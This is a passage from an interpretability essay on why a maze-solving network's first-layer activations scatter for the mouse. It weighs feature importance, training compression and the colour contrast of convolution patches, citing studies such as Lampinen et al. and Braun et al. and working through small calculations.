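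How frequency affects vector length is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features tended to have longer vectors in networks whose training pulled every vector towards a length of 1. Guo and colleagues found that, among fully represented features, frequent ones had shorter vectors, even though they took up more dimensions and had less interference. A feature that takes up more dimensions therefore doesn't necessarily have a larger offset.

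In this model, the points for the mouse would scatter only if they contained different features, or the same features at different strengths. Supporting the importance view therefore requires evidence about what happens to variation within a concept.

### What training compresses

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways a network can learn, called lazy and rich. In lazy learning, the hidden layer stays close to a random transformation of the input, and the network learns mainly by changing how it uses that layer. In rich learning, the hidden layer itself changes, emphasising relevant features over irrelevant ones.

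In the task, people saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and had to learn which to plant in each of two gardens. Whether a tree grew depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other. The researchers also trained networks on a simplified version, using the strength of the initial connections to make learning lazy or rich. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review from the same group, reports that lazy networks kept the trees in a grid of leafiness and branchiness, because a random expansion of the input roughly preserves which trees are similar. Rich networks compressed whichever property was irrelevant in the current garden.

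This kind of learning can make one concept tighter and another wider. Suppose that leafiness and branchiness can each be −1 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and only leafiness matters in the current garden. A lazy network keeps these values, while a rich network doubles leafiness and shrinks branchiness to a tenth. (These numbers are invented.)

| Concept | Spread after lazy learning | Spread after rich learning |
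|---|---|---|
| All trees | 2 | 4.01 |
| Leafy trees | 1 | 0.01 |
| Branchy trees | 1 | 4 |

The activations for leafy trees form a compact cluster because all leafy trees require the same decision, while those for branchy trees are spread out because some branchy trees should be planted in a given place and others shouldn't. A concept's spread depends on whether its members require different responses, and a concept can be vital to the task even if they don't.

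Similar studies cover recurrent networks, which process an input over a series of time steps. *KPFlow* (2025) examines how training collapses the dynamics of these networks. It cites a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper by Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues whose title describes gradient-based learning as "balancing compression and expansion". *Compression Through Time* (2026) relates compression in recurrent networks to how separability, stationarity and capacity interact. Task relevance may therefore not be the only reason that activations become more compact.

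A network can also perform well without compressing irrelevant variation. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, researchers trained recurrent networks to predict the next sensory input in a task where the same input could occur in different underlying situations. The networks predicted accurately, but their activations for the same input in different situations remained highly correlated. These activations had to differ only in the few dimensions that the networks used for prediction. Variation in the many other dimensions had no effect on performance, yet it could make up most of a concept's spread.

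### Important concepts can be compact

Importance could just as easily make the mouse points cluster, because a network benefits from treating all instances of an important class alike, as in neural collapse. The corners are also a problem for the view that important features spread out. Corner points form tight clusters, even though corners show where the walls turn and a network can't find a route through a maze without information about its walls.

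A defender of the view could reply that the mouse calls for different responses in different situations. A mouse with an open path above it may need to move up, while a mouse with a wall above it can't. The mouse would then be like the branchy trees in the tree task, and each type of corner would be like the leafy trees. If so, mouse points should lie close together when they call for the same move and far apart when they call for different ones.

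The reply is more plausible for deep layers than for the first layer, where Trim and Grayston saw the scatter most clearly. In the first layer, two mice with identical surroundings produce identical points, even if one should move up and the other right. The pixel vectors don't contain the mouse's position in the maze, which later layers can get only from where in the image those vectors occur. The first layer can detect whether wall or floor is right beside the mouse, which affects the available moves, but not which of those moves leads to the cheese.

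Importance could still scatter the first-layer points in a simpler way, by strengthening the network's response to the mouse's colour. Suppose a channel adds g to its output for each mouse pixel in its patch and nothing for other pixels. The 20 patches that overlap a 2×3-pixel mouse each contain between one and six mouse pixels, with an average of 2.7 and a variance of 2.2.

| Output per mouse pixel (g) | Spread of the 20 points | Offset |
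|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 8.1 |

If training tripled g because the task required locating the mouse, the offset would triple and the spread would become nine times as large. The points would scatter even though the channel indicates the same thing at every location, that the mouse is there. Any filter that adds up the mouse's colour across the patch would spread the points in this way, but a filter that used only the central pixel of each patch would give the same output at all six mouse pixels.

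This is the most plausible version of the importance explanation for the first layer. It accounts for both the scatter and the distance from other points. It would also explain why the cheese scatters less, if it does, because training would strengthen the response to yellow less in a network that relied less on the cheese. However, g might have been large before training began. To show that importance was responsible, researchers would have to compare the layer before and after training and find that its response to the mouse grew more than its response to other parts of the maze.

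## The case that spread reflects colour contrast and surroundings in the input

A first layer with random weights would also scatter the mouse's points. Each point depends on a patch of nine pixels, so it changes with where the mouse lies in the patch and what else the patch contains. The mouse also differs in colour from the browns around it. Trim and Grayston hint at this explanation when they mention that their mouse was close to more things than their cheese was. This explanation is the easiest of the three to work out in detail, because the first layer only multiplies and adds.

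### What one mouse pixel adds

The argument follows from the definition of a convolution and isn't a published finding about this network. Number the positions in a 3×3 patch from 1 to 9, and let xₖ be the colour at position k, written as three numbers. Each position has its own matrix of weights Wₖ, with a row for each of the 64 channels and a column for each of the three colours. The point for the patch is:

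y = b + W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₉x₉

Here b is a list of 64 constants, one per channel, which shift every point equally. Trim and Grayston took their first-layer points after this step and before any other operation.

Let f be the colour of the floor and m the colour of the mouse. If a mouse pixel replaces a floor pixel at position k, the point moves by:

Wₖ(m − f)

If the mouse covers several positions, the movements add up. Each movement is proportional to the colour contrast m − f, so doubling the contrast doubles all the distances and quadruples the spread.

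A small example shows the scatter. Suppose the image has only brightness, the floor's brightness is 2, and the mouse is a single pixel of brightness 5. The layer has two channels. The first subtracts the left column of the patch from the right column, and the second subtracts the bottom row from the top row. Plain floor gives (0, 0), and the mouse gives nine different points:

| | Mouse in left column | Mouse in middle column | Mouse in right column |
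|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Middle row | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Bottom row | (−3, −3) | (0, −3) | (3, −3) |

These points have a spread of 12 and surround the point for plain floor, although the mouse has one flat colour and neither channel is specialised for it. With a mouse of brightness 3, the spread would be only 1.3. If both channels added up all nine pixels, every patch containing the mouse would give the same point, 3 units from the floor's point along each axis, and the spread would be zero. A nonzero spread therefore requires weights that vary by position.

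If every weight is an independent random number with a mean of zero, the nine movements point in unrelated directions. On average, the spread of a one-pixel mouse's points then accounts for 8/9 of their mean squared distance from the floor's point, and the shift of their mean for the other 1/9. For a mouse of 2×3 pixels, the shares are 70% and 30%. An untrained layer should therefore scatter the mouse's points.

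The same equation explains why the mouse points lie outside the cloud, which a low pixel count could not. A patch contains 27 numbers, so the points occupy at most 27 of the 64 dimensions. If walls and floor each had one flat colour, patches of wall and floor would use only nine, because they could differ only in which of the nine positions contain wall. According to Trim and Grayston, the image has four main colours: dark brown, light brown, yellow and grey. Unless the change in colour from floor to mouse is a multiple of the change from floor to wall, the mouse adds as many as nine directions that wall and floor points cannot use, and the cheese adds as many as nine more. This holds for almost any weights, trained or random. How far the points move in those directions depends on the contrast and the weights, neither of which Trim and Grayston give.

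### Counting the patches

Counting also gives the number of different points an object can produce. Along one direction, a three-pixel patch can overlap an object s pixels wide in s + 2 ways. A straight edge can fall in only two places inside the patch, after the first pixel or after the second. A corner is where two edges meet, so it can fall in 2 × 2 places.

| Shape on a plain background | Different 3×3 patches |
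|---|---|
| One-pixel object | 9 |
| Square object of side s, up to 3 pixels | (s + 2)² |
| Straight edge | 2 |
| Corner | 4 |

(Larger squares also give 25, because the additional positions only repeat patches already counted.)

These counts apply to the maze because each maze square is two or three pixels wide. A three-pixel patch can't reach both sides of a wall or corridor, so it contains at most one vertical edge and one horizontal edge. The maze's construction limits the patterns further. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out that squares with two even coordinates are always corridor and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. Every two-by-two block of squares has one of each, diagonally opposite, so two walls can never touch only at their corners.

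With flat colours, the walls and floor of any maze can therefore produce only 42 different patches away from the image border: 32 with a corner, eight with a straight edge, one of plain wall and one of plain floor. The four sub-clusters for each type of corner come from the image and the patch size. Training can't create a fifth sub-cluster, but it affects how far apart the four lie.

Three other details that Trim and Grayston reported also follow from the equation:

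- The clusters for one type of corner seemed to have a geometric relationship that matched the positions of their pixels in the image. The four points should form a parallelogram, apart from a displacement equal to the movement caused by the patch's central pixel.
- Some walls had a class for their interior and others did not. A patch can consist entirely of wall only where the wall is three pixels thick.
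- The outer edges of the maze had their own classes, which were consistent along each edge but differed between edges. The layer surrounds the image with a border of zeros one pixel wide, as an open implementation of the same architecture shows (duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala*). On the left edge of the image, the zeros fill the left column of the patch, and on the top edge they fill the top row.

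Trim and Grayston asked whether the edge classes exist because later layers use them or because of how convolution works. Convolution is enough to create them, but later layers may still use them. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025), a study of this architecture on Procgen, cites earlier work in which convolutional networks learned absolute positions from the zeros around the image. Knowing absolute positions would help a network that often heads for the top-right corner.

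### One mouse label and 32 corner labels

The two-channel example shows how much it matters that Trim and Grayston compared single-view corner clusters with the whole mouse. Suppose that walls have the same brightness as the mouse, and count each view once:

| Label | Views included | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| One corner sub-cluster | 1 | 0 |
| One type of corner | 4 | 4.5 |
| All corners | 32 | 45 |
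| Mouse of 2×3 pixels | 20 | 52 |

The mouse looks far more scattered than any corner sub-cluster, but only slightly more than corners as a whole. A fair comparison would either treat "corner" as one concept or split the mouse into its separate views.

Dividing the mouse requires more than one image, but images of a single maze with the mouse in different positions would be enough. A full-size maze has 169 squares with two even coordinates, and a maze without loops needs 168 more corridor squares to connect them. Placing the mouse on each of these 337 squares would produce about 2,200 mouse points. Mini and colleagues already ran the network with the mouse on every free square of a maze to map the network's preferred moves.

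The points should then gather into tight clusters wherever the surroundings match. For example, a mouse drawn as 2×3 pixels may sit on a square whose coordinates are both even. The four diagonal neighbours of such a square are always wall, so only the squares directly above, below, left and right of it can vary. A patch centred on a corner pixel of the mouse reaches two of these squares, so there are four possible combinations of wall and floor. A patch centred on either of the other two pixels reaches only one, so there are two possibilities. The mouse's six pixels can therefore produce at most 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20 different points. A hundred such positions would give 600 points in at most 20 places, or at least 30 per place on average.

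Pooling different mazes should have the same effect, but only if they have the same colours, since Procgen changes the wall colours from one maze to another. The mouse may also cover 2×2 or 3×3 pixels, depending on how its square lines up with the image's pixels, and each size would have its own clusters.

This prediction is very unlikely to fail, because the clusters would blur only if colours varied more than they appear to. Even if confirmed, it would not explain the distances between the points.

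### What lies next to the mouse

Surroundings can move a point farther than the mouse does. In the two-channel example, a patch with the mouse pixel in the centre and floor everywhere else gives (0, 0), but filling the left column with wall moves the point to (−9, 0). The mouse pixel alone never moved a point by more than 4.2 units. A mouse with walls on some sides and open corridor on others will therefore have more scattered points than the same mouse on open floor.

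This could explain why the cheese, which had floor on all sides, seemed less dispersed. But in an ordinary maze, every corridor square touches at least one wall square at a side or corner. Either the picture of the cheese leaves a margin of floor inside its own square, or the maze was unusual, perhaps drawn with the authors' maze editor. In both cases, the difference between mouse and cheese would reflect that image much more than the network.

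### How training could still matter

Contrast and surroundings determine which patches the layer receives, but the weights determine how far apart the resulting points lie. The importance explanation requires a stronger response to the mouse's colour after training, which a researcher can measure as a gain. For a colour difference c, such as m − f, the gain is:

G(c) = √((‖W₁c‖² + … + ‖W₉c‖²)/9) / ‖c‖

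This is the typical distance a point moves when one pixel changes colour, divided by the size of the colour change. In the two-channel example, it is √12/3, or about 1.15.

Since training may have enlarged all the weights, the relevant number is how much the gain for the mouse grew compared with the gain for walls:

selective gain = [G(m − f) after training ÷ before] ÷ [G(w − f) after training ÷ before]

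where w is the colour of the walls. A value of 1 means that training amplified the mouse's colour no more than the wall's, and contrast is enough to explain any difference between them. A value of 2 would mean that training made the mouse's spread about four times as large as contrast alone predicts, provided that the pattern of weights across the patch stayed similar.

In a layer with normally distributed random weights, the squared gain is an average over 64 channels and nine positions, or 576 numbers, so chance changes the gain by only about 3%, whatever the colour. The two "before" values therefore nearly cancel, and a researcher could estimate the selective gain using only the trained layer's 1,728 weights and three colours from the image. Neither Trim and Grayston nor Mini and colleagues report this calculation.

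A high selective gain would support the importance explanation but not prove it, since training could amplify a colour for other reasons. If the explanation is right and the network relies more on the mouse than on the cheese, the selective gain should be higher for grey than for yellow. Comparisons between games would be harder to interpret, because designers probably tend to give important objects colours that stand out.

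### What random networks can produce

Experiments on language models show how much structure a network can have before it learns anything. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It approximates each set of activations x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + constant

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each z is a number that the autoencoder computes from x. There are many more directions than dimensions, but training makes almost all the z values zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to one recognisable feature, such as legal language. A direction together with its z value is called a latent.

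Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout or everywhere except in the vectors for words
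- a control, in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared

They then had another language model write an explanation of what activates each latent. They scored each explanation by how well the model could use it to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the latent. Scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained network, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. An easily explained latent is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the corresponding feature.

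One of their possible explanations also applies to the maze. Suppose the input is already a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. A random layer therefore keeps the structure of its input, so a random first layer would keep the 42 patches of wall and floor separate. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more.

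Training did make a difference in deeper layers, where the trained models' latents responded to a wider variety of words while the random models' latents remained tied to one or a few. The average scores didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, one of chess-playing models and one of single-layer language models, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. In the maze, tidy corner clusters are evidence of learning only if an untrained network lacks them.

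The choice of control also matters. On several measures, the trained Pythia models resembled versions with new random weights more than they resembled their starting points, possibly because training had changed the overall size of the weights. A maze study could compare the trained network with its starting weights to find everything that training changed, and with random weights of the trained size to find which differences remain after allowing for scale.

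A sparse autoencoder trained on the maze layer might describe walls well and miss the mouse, whatever the network had learned about the mouse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. On real language models, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values had latents that were nearly as easy to explain as those of ordinary autoencoders (scores of 0.87 and 0.90).

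### Deeper layers and the flood fill

The derivation covers only the first layer. The network then applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, followed by ReLU and further convolutions. As Trumpp and colleagues describe it, the architecture repeats the same block three times: a convolution, max pooling that halves the width and height, and two pairs of convolutions. With each step, an activation depends on a larger region of the image, known as its receptive field. For the three layers that Trim and Grayston examined, the maximum sizes are:

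| Layer | Grid of locations | Receptive field in pixels | In maze squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64×64 | 3×3 | about 1 across |
| Second convolution | 32×32 | 9×9 | about 3½ across |
| After eight convolutions | 16×16 | 45×45 | about 17½ across |

By the third of these layers, hardly any two locations have the same surroundings. This may be why hierarchical clustering put so many points in that layer in classes of their own. A mouse near the middle of the image can affect up to 144 of the 256 locations, which would explain why it seemed to separate more points from the rest.

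Growing receptive fields also weaken the suggestion that the second convolution starts a flood fill. A 2×3-pixel mouse affects only 0.5% of the locations in the first layer, but it can affect 25 or 30 of 1,024 in the second, or nearly 3%. The mouse's region would therefore expand even with random weights. Its activations would also vary by direction, because the mouse lies on the left of the receptive field for locations to its right and at the bottom for locations above it. Clustering could easily separate the corridor to the right from the corridor above, roughly matching the classes that Trim and Grayston interpreted as "mouse goes right" and "mouse goes up". At this depth, the mouse's influence ends about four pixels away, so a flood fill could have covered only a square or two.

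A real flood fill has to stop at walls. Researchers could test for this with four versions of an image: with both the mouse and an extra wall, with only one of them, and with neither. At any location, the interaction between mouse and wall is:

interaction = y(both) − y(mouse only) − y(wall only) + y(neither)

In the first layer, the interaction is always zero when the mouse and the wall replace different floor pixels, because their effects on the activations add up. The first layer therefore can't carry out any part of a flood fill. From the second convolution on, pooling and ReLU can produce an interaction even in an untrained network. Evidence for a flood fill would be an interaction that is much stronger after training and appears mainly where the wall cuts a location off from the mouse.

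By its last convolutional layer, the network combines information about the mouse with the layout of the maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese, and rotated both to get eight mazes. One channel in that layer had a total activation above 35 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. Local contrast can't account for this, because the channel's response depends on where a path leads. But high values appeared only around the mouse, so the result doesn't suggest that the mouse's signal spreads along the corridors.

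For deep layers, researchers can measure an object's effect directly instead of deriving it. Mini and colleagues measured the cheese's effect about halfway through the network by running the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracting one set of 32,768 activations from the other. In the first layer, this difference would be identical in every maze with the same floor colour and cheese position. Halfway through the network, walls could change the difference, but subtracting it often made the network act as if the cheese were absent, and a difference measured in one maze could still work in another. An object's effect can therefore remain fairly independent of its surroundings even where the simple equation no longer applies.

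## Do features that matter equally take up equal room?

If importance determines how much of activation space a feature takes up, equally important features should take up equal amounts. The same should be true of equally common features if frequency determines it. The maze network is a poor test of either prediction, because nobody knows exactly which features it needs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on artificial tasks in which they set each feature's role and prevalence. Features that were equally important and equally common still took up very different amounts of room.

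### Networks with several outputs

Each feature the networks had to compute had its own output and contributed to no other. The features were also statistically independent, so the value of one gave no information about another. Lampinen and colleagues say that such features have the same computational role, by which they mean what a feature contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Features with the same role may still differ greatly in how hard they are to compute.

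Training usually continued until the network output every feature with more than 95% accuracy on new inputs, and often 100%, so the network had learned even the features that took up little room.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros (64 according to the appendix). The easy feature was the value of a single digit, which the researchers copied to four positions in most runs. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd (the sum modulo 2). Changing any one of the four reverses the answer, so a network has to combine all of them. The remaining digits were random noise.

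The researchers analysed the last of the network's four hidden layers, which has 64 units. Both outputs are weighted sums of these units, so the network processes the two features in the same way from this layer on.

### Explained variance

To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value. For a feature that is either present or absent, the best prediction is the mean of the points with that value. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and tested it on another:

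explained variance = 1 − (mean squared distance of the points from their predictions) ÷ (mean squared distance of the points from M)

M is the mean of all points, as before. The result is 0 if the feature's value gives no information about a point's position and 1 if it completely determines that position.

For a binary feature, this has a simpler form. Let p be the feature's prevalence, d the distance between the mean of the points that have the feature and the mean of those that don't, and T the mean squared distance of all points from M. Then:

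explained variance = p(1 − p)d² ÷ T

T = p(1 − p)d² + the average spread within the two groups

Spread appears only in T, so a wider spread lowers the explained variance. In the earlier ten-point example, concept A was a tight cluster far from the centre, and knowing which points belong to it explains 66% of the variance. Concept B had the widest spread, but its mean lay exactly at the centre, so it explains none.

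Explained variance is therefore closer to a measure of offset than of spread. You can still use it to calculate the average spread of the two groups, which is (1 − explained variance) × T.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained the network ten times from different random weights. It learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much more slowly, but ended with perfect accuracy on both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses these results, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

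Both features were present in half of the inputs, and T is the same for any two features in the same layer, so the tenfold difference must come from d². The two groups of points are therefore about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

The two features also differed in spread. The average spread within a group is less than 50% of T when we group the points by the easy feature and about 95% when we group them by the hard feature. Neither frequency nor importance can explain the difference, because both were equal for the two features.

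A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster contained a mix of both values of the hard feature. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network had learned one feature.

The hard feature appeared on the third component. When the researchers gave networks two, three or four easy features to learn, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. In another test, they discarded all but the top components of a network's activations. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, while accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

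### Why the easy feature takes up more room

Some of the difference exists before training. In an untrained network, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, and that feature already explained more of the layer's variance than the hard one did.

Training then widened the gap. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. In networks with four features, adding hard features to the task increased the easier features' share of the variance, while adding easy features reduced the share of the others.

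Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first to test whether the order of learning mattered. The hard feature initially explained more variance, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the networks began to learn both. The easy feature still explained more variance at the end of training, though by a smaller margin than when networks learned both features simultaneously.

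The remaining difference comes partly from how a network can compute a hard feature. One natural way to find out whether four inputs have an odd sum is to add them up first, which gives a number from 0 to 4. Imagine a layer with two channels, one for this sum and one for whether it is odd:

| Channel | Variance | Variance explained by odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four inputs (0 to 4) | 1 | 0 |
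| Odd or even (1 or 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 1.25 | 0.25, or 20% of the total |

The sum averages 2 for both odd and even inputs, so the odd-or-even label explains none of the variance in the first channel. The whole layer helps compute the hard feature, but the label explains only a fifth of the layer's variance. The other four fifths is variation within the odd and even groups.

Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by giving the regression a separate label for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs, so that it could capture any function of those inputs, including their sum. They tested six hard features of varying difficulty this way. The gap remained large when the network learned the easy and hard features at the same time, but disappeared when it learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance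 than the easy feature did.

The bias towards easy features was stronger in deeper networks and in those with smaller initial weights, while layer width made little difference. With moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, networks trained with several common algorithms slightly favoured the hard feature instead.

### Rare features and p(1 − p)

Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence with two easy and two hard features in the same network. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. Across 32 runs, the rare features tended to explain less variance than the common features of the same difficulty, even though the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for all four. The researchers suggest that common features in effect receive more updates, so the network learns them earlier.

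However, explained variance depends on prevalence even if the network treats the features identically. Suppose it separates both by the same distance:

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Separation (d) | 2 | 2 |
| Variance due to the feature, p(1 − p)d² | 1 | 0.36 |
| Offset of points with the feature, (1 − p)d | 1 | 1.8 |

The common feature explains 2.8 times as much variance as the rare one because p(1 − p), where p is how often a feature appears, is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. However, the rare feature has the larger offset.

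The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so rare features were also rare in the measurement data. Lampinen and colleagues don't mention correcting for this, and their discussion gives no ratio to compare with 2.8. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the network separates rare features less.

Existing results could be used to check this by dividing each feature's explained variance by its p(1 − p), which gives a fair comparison of d² because T is the same for all four features. Another way would be to measure explained variance on test inputs that contain each feature half the time. If the common feature still explained more variance, rarity during training would have reduced the rarer features' separation.

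Theory gives some reason to expect features that matter equally to take up unequal room. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) studies classes of unequal size using a model in which the last layer's activations can vary freely. The training objective combines squared error with penalties on large weights and activations. In the best solution, the class means are at right angles to one another, and each mean's distance from zero depends on the size of its class.

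The loss for a single class shows why. Let n be the number of examples in the class, out of N altogether. If a is the length of its activations and b the length of its classifier vector, then:

loss from the class = (n/2N)(ab − 1)² + (λ_W/2)b² + (λ_H/2)na²

λ_W and λ_H set the strength of the penalties. Every example in a class adds to the penalty on activations, but the class has only one classifier vector, so long activations add less to the total penalty when the class is rare. When the penalties are weak, the product ab stays close to 1 and a² is proportional to 1/√n, so a class with a quarter as many examples has activations about 1.4 times as long. If a class is too rare for the strength of the penalties, its activations shrink to zero.

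These are mutually exclusive classes rather than independent features, so the calculation may not apply to the networks Lampinen and colleagues trained. But it shows that a rare feature can explain less variance and still lie farther from the other points, as the mouse does in the maze network.

### Colour, texture and shape

The same researchers trained networks on images of a single object, which had one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes. Each network had to report all three properties. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance. This fits the earlier results, since a network can identify the colour from a single pixel but needs many pixels to recognise the shape.

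In residual networks, which add the input of a group of layers to its output, shape ended up explaining the most variance instead. These networks also learned colour first and shape last, and colour briefly explained the most variance before shape overtook it. In this case, learning a feature early didn't give it more room in the end.

Adding two more objects to each image changed the result again. Colour and texture now explained more variance than shape, although the network had to report only the first object's properties. The researchers had also reduced the possible answers for each property from ten to two. That change alone narrowed shape's lead without reversing it, so the extra objects were probably the main cause. Irrelevant surroundings can therefore change how much room the relevant features take up.

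The number of possible answers had a clearer effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When transformers reported several facts about a sentence, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. In another task, transformers classified strings of nested brackets. The type of the first bracket explained the most variance near the output, while the maximum depth of nesting explained the most at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. How much variance a feature explained was not clearly related to how well the network had learned it.

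### Small differences can have large effects

The network might not use a feature that explains little variance. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues intervened on one of the networks that had an easy and a hard feature. They took the activations that the regression predicted when a feature was present and subtracted those it predicted when the feature was absent. Then they shifted the activations for each test input by positive or negative multiples of this difference.

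Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing any answer about the hard feature. Moving them along the hard feature's direction reversed every answer about the hard feature and none about the easy one, unless the movement was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature also took a smaller movement.

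A smaller push is enough for the hard feature because the points for its two answers are closer together. The output must have larger weights along that feature's direction to produce equally confident answers from a smaller difference. If the easy feature's groups are 3.2 times as far apart, the hard feature's direction needs about 3.2 times the weight.

Measures of importance can therefore disagree. The easy feature looks ten times as important as the hard one when measured by explained variance, but the hard feature looks more important when measured by the effect of a push of fixed size. Fully replacing "present" with "absent" reverses one answer for either feature, so the two are equally important by that measure.

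Most of the layer's dimensions don't affect the answers. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer. Points could scatter widely across the other 62 without changing the network's behaviour.

Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for strong signals in the activations, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one.

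### The same outputs from different activations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that a network's outputs place few limits on how its activations are arranged. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which compute the hidden activations h = W₁x and the output y = W₂h. Any invertible matrix Q can change the hidden layer without changing the output:

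y = W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The hidden activations become Qh, and the second layer undoes the change.

For example, suppose each of two hidden channels represents one feature, with a value of 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent. Both features are present in half of the inputs. Now multiply the first channel by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
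| Variance explained by feature 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Variance explained by feature 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Spread of points with feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of points with feature 2 | 1 | 9 |

The network gives the same output as before for every input, so neither feature has become more important. Feature 2's points are nine times as spread out only because feature 1 varies among them.

Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that links items to their places in a hierarchy. These weights arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

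Requiring the network to tolerate small random changes in its weights does restrict the arrangement. The best solutions then keep both the hidden activations and the outgoing weights small. Stretching a channel enlarges the activations, and shrinking it enlarges the outgoing weights. All the best solutions therefore have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the task. Requiring accuracy on new inputs or tolerance of noisy inputs doesn't fix the pattern in this way.

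The formula for these solutions also predicts how a feature's prevalence, p, should affect the variance it explains. For independent features that are simple linear functions of the input, this variance is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) if each target is measured from its mean. A feature present in 50% of inputs would then explain about 1.7 times as much variance as one present in 10%, but the rare feature's separation would be about 1.3 times as large. For easy features, a measured variance ratio near 1.7 would suggest that the network had found such a solution, while a ratio above 2.8 would support the idea that rarity reduces separation.

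Activations in nonlinear networks can also change without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the digit it predicted for any training image. Researchers can also keep the output exactly the same. Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, they can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive factor if they divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. They can also add units with no outgoing weights, which may scatter the points but can't affect the output.

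The same scaling would work in the maze network, because max pooling also preserves it. Someone could amplify a first-layer channel that responds to grey, compensate in the later layers, and greatly increase the mouse's spread without changing any of the network's moves. So the spread in one layer can't establish the mouse's importance by itself. Inferring importance from spread also requires evidence that training tends to produce wide spread for important features and not for others.

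Training favours some arrangements over others, so the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe doesn't make activations arbitrary in practice. For example, the results for easy and hard features show that training tends to give equally important features unequal room.

### From artificial tasks to the maze

These experiments rule out the simple view that a feature's room is proportional to its importance. They don't show whether importance has any effect, because Lampinen and colleagues kept all features equally important.

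Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either, because the largest difference was between features with the same prevalence. The effect of prevalence may be partly or entirely due to p(1 − p). Even if a corrected comparison confirmed the effect, it would mean that rare features have less separation. That doesn't by itself make points scatter, and it would make it harder to explain why the mouse lies so far outside the cloud.

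Ease of computation is a better explanation for the mouse. A network can identify the mouse from a single grey pixel but needs several pixels to identify a corner. If networks separate easy features more widely, the mouse should lie far from other points, and to some extent this should be true even before training. But the cheese is just as easy to identify by its colour, so ease of computation can't explain a difference between the mouse and the cheese.

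This comparison has the same weakness as the one with neural collapse. Lampinen and colleagues mostly examined layers near the output of small networks that learned to report each feature, whereas the maze results come from the first layer of a network trained with rewards. Each of their inputs produced one point, while a single maze produces 4,096. They note that biases might differ on realistic data with many entangled features, although they cite compatible results from larger networks trained on photographs.

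The change from shape to colour in residual networks is another reason for caution, because the maze network also has residual connections. They come after the first layer, so they can't change how its weights map a patch to a point, but they may affect which weights it learns.

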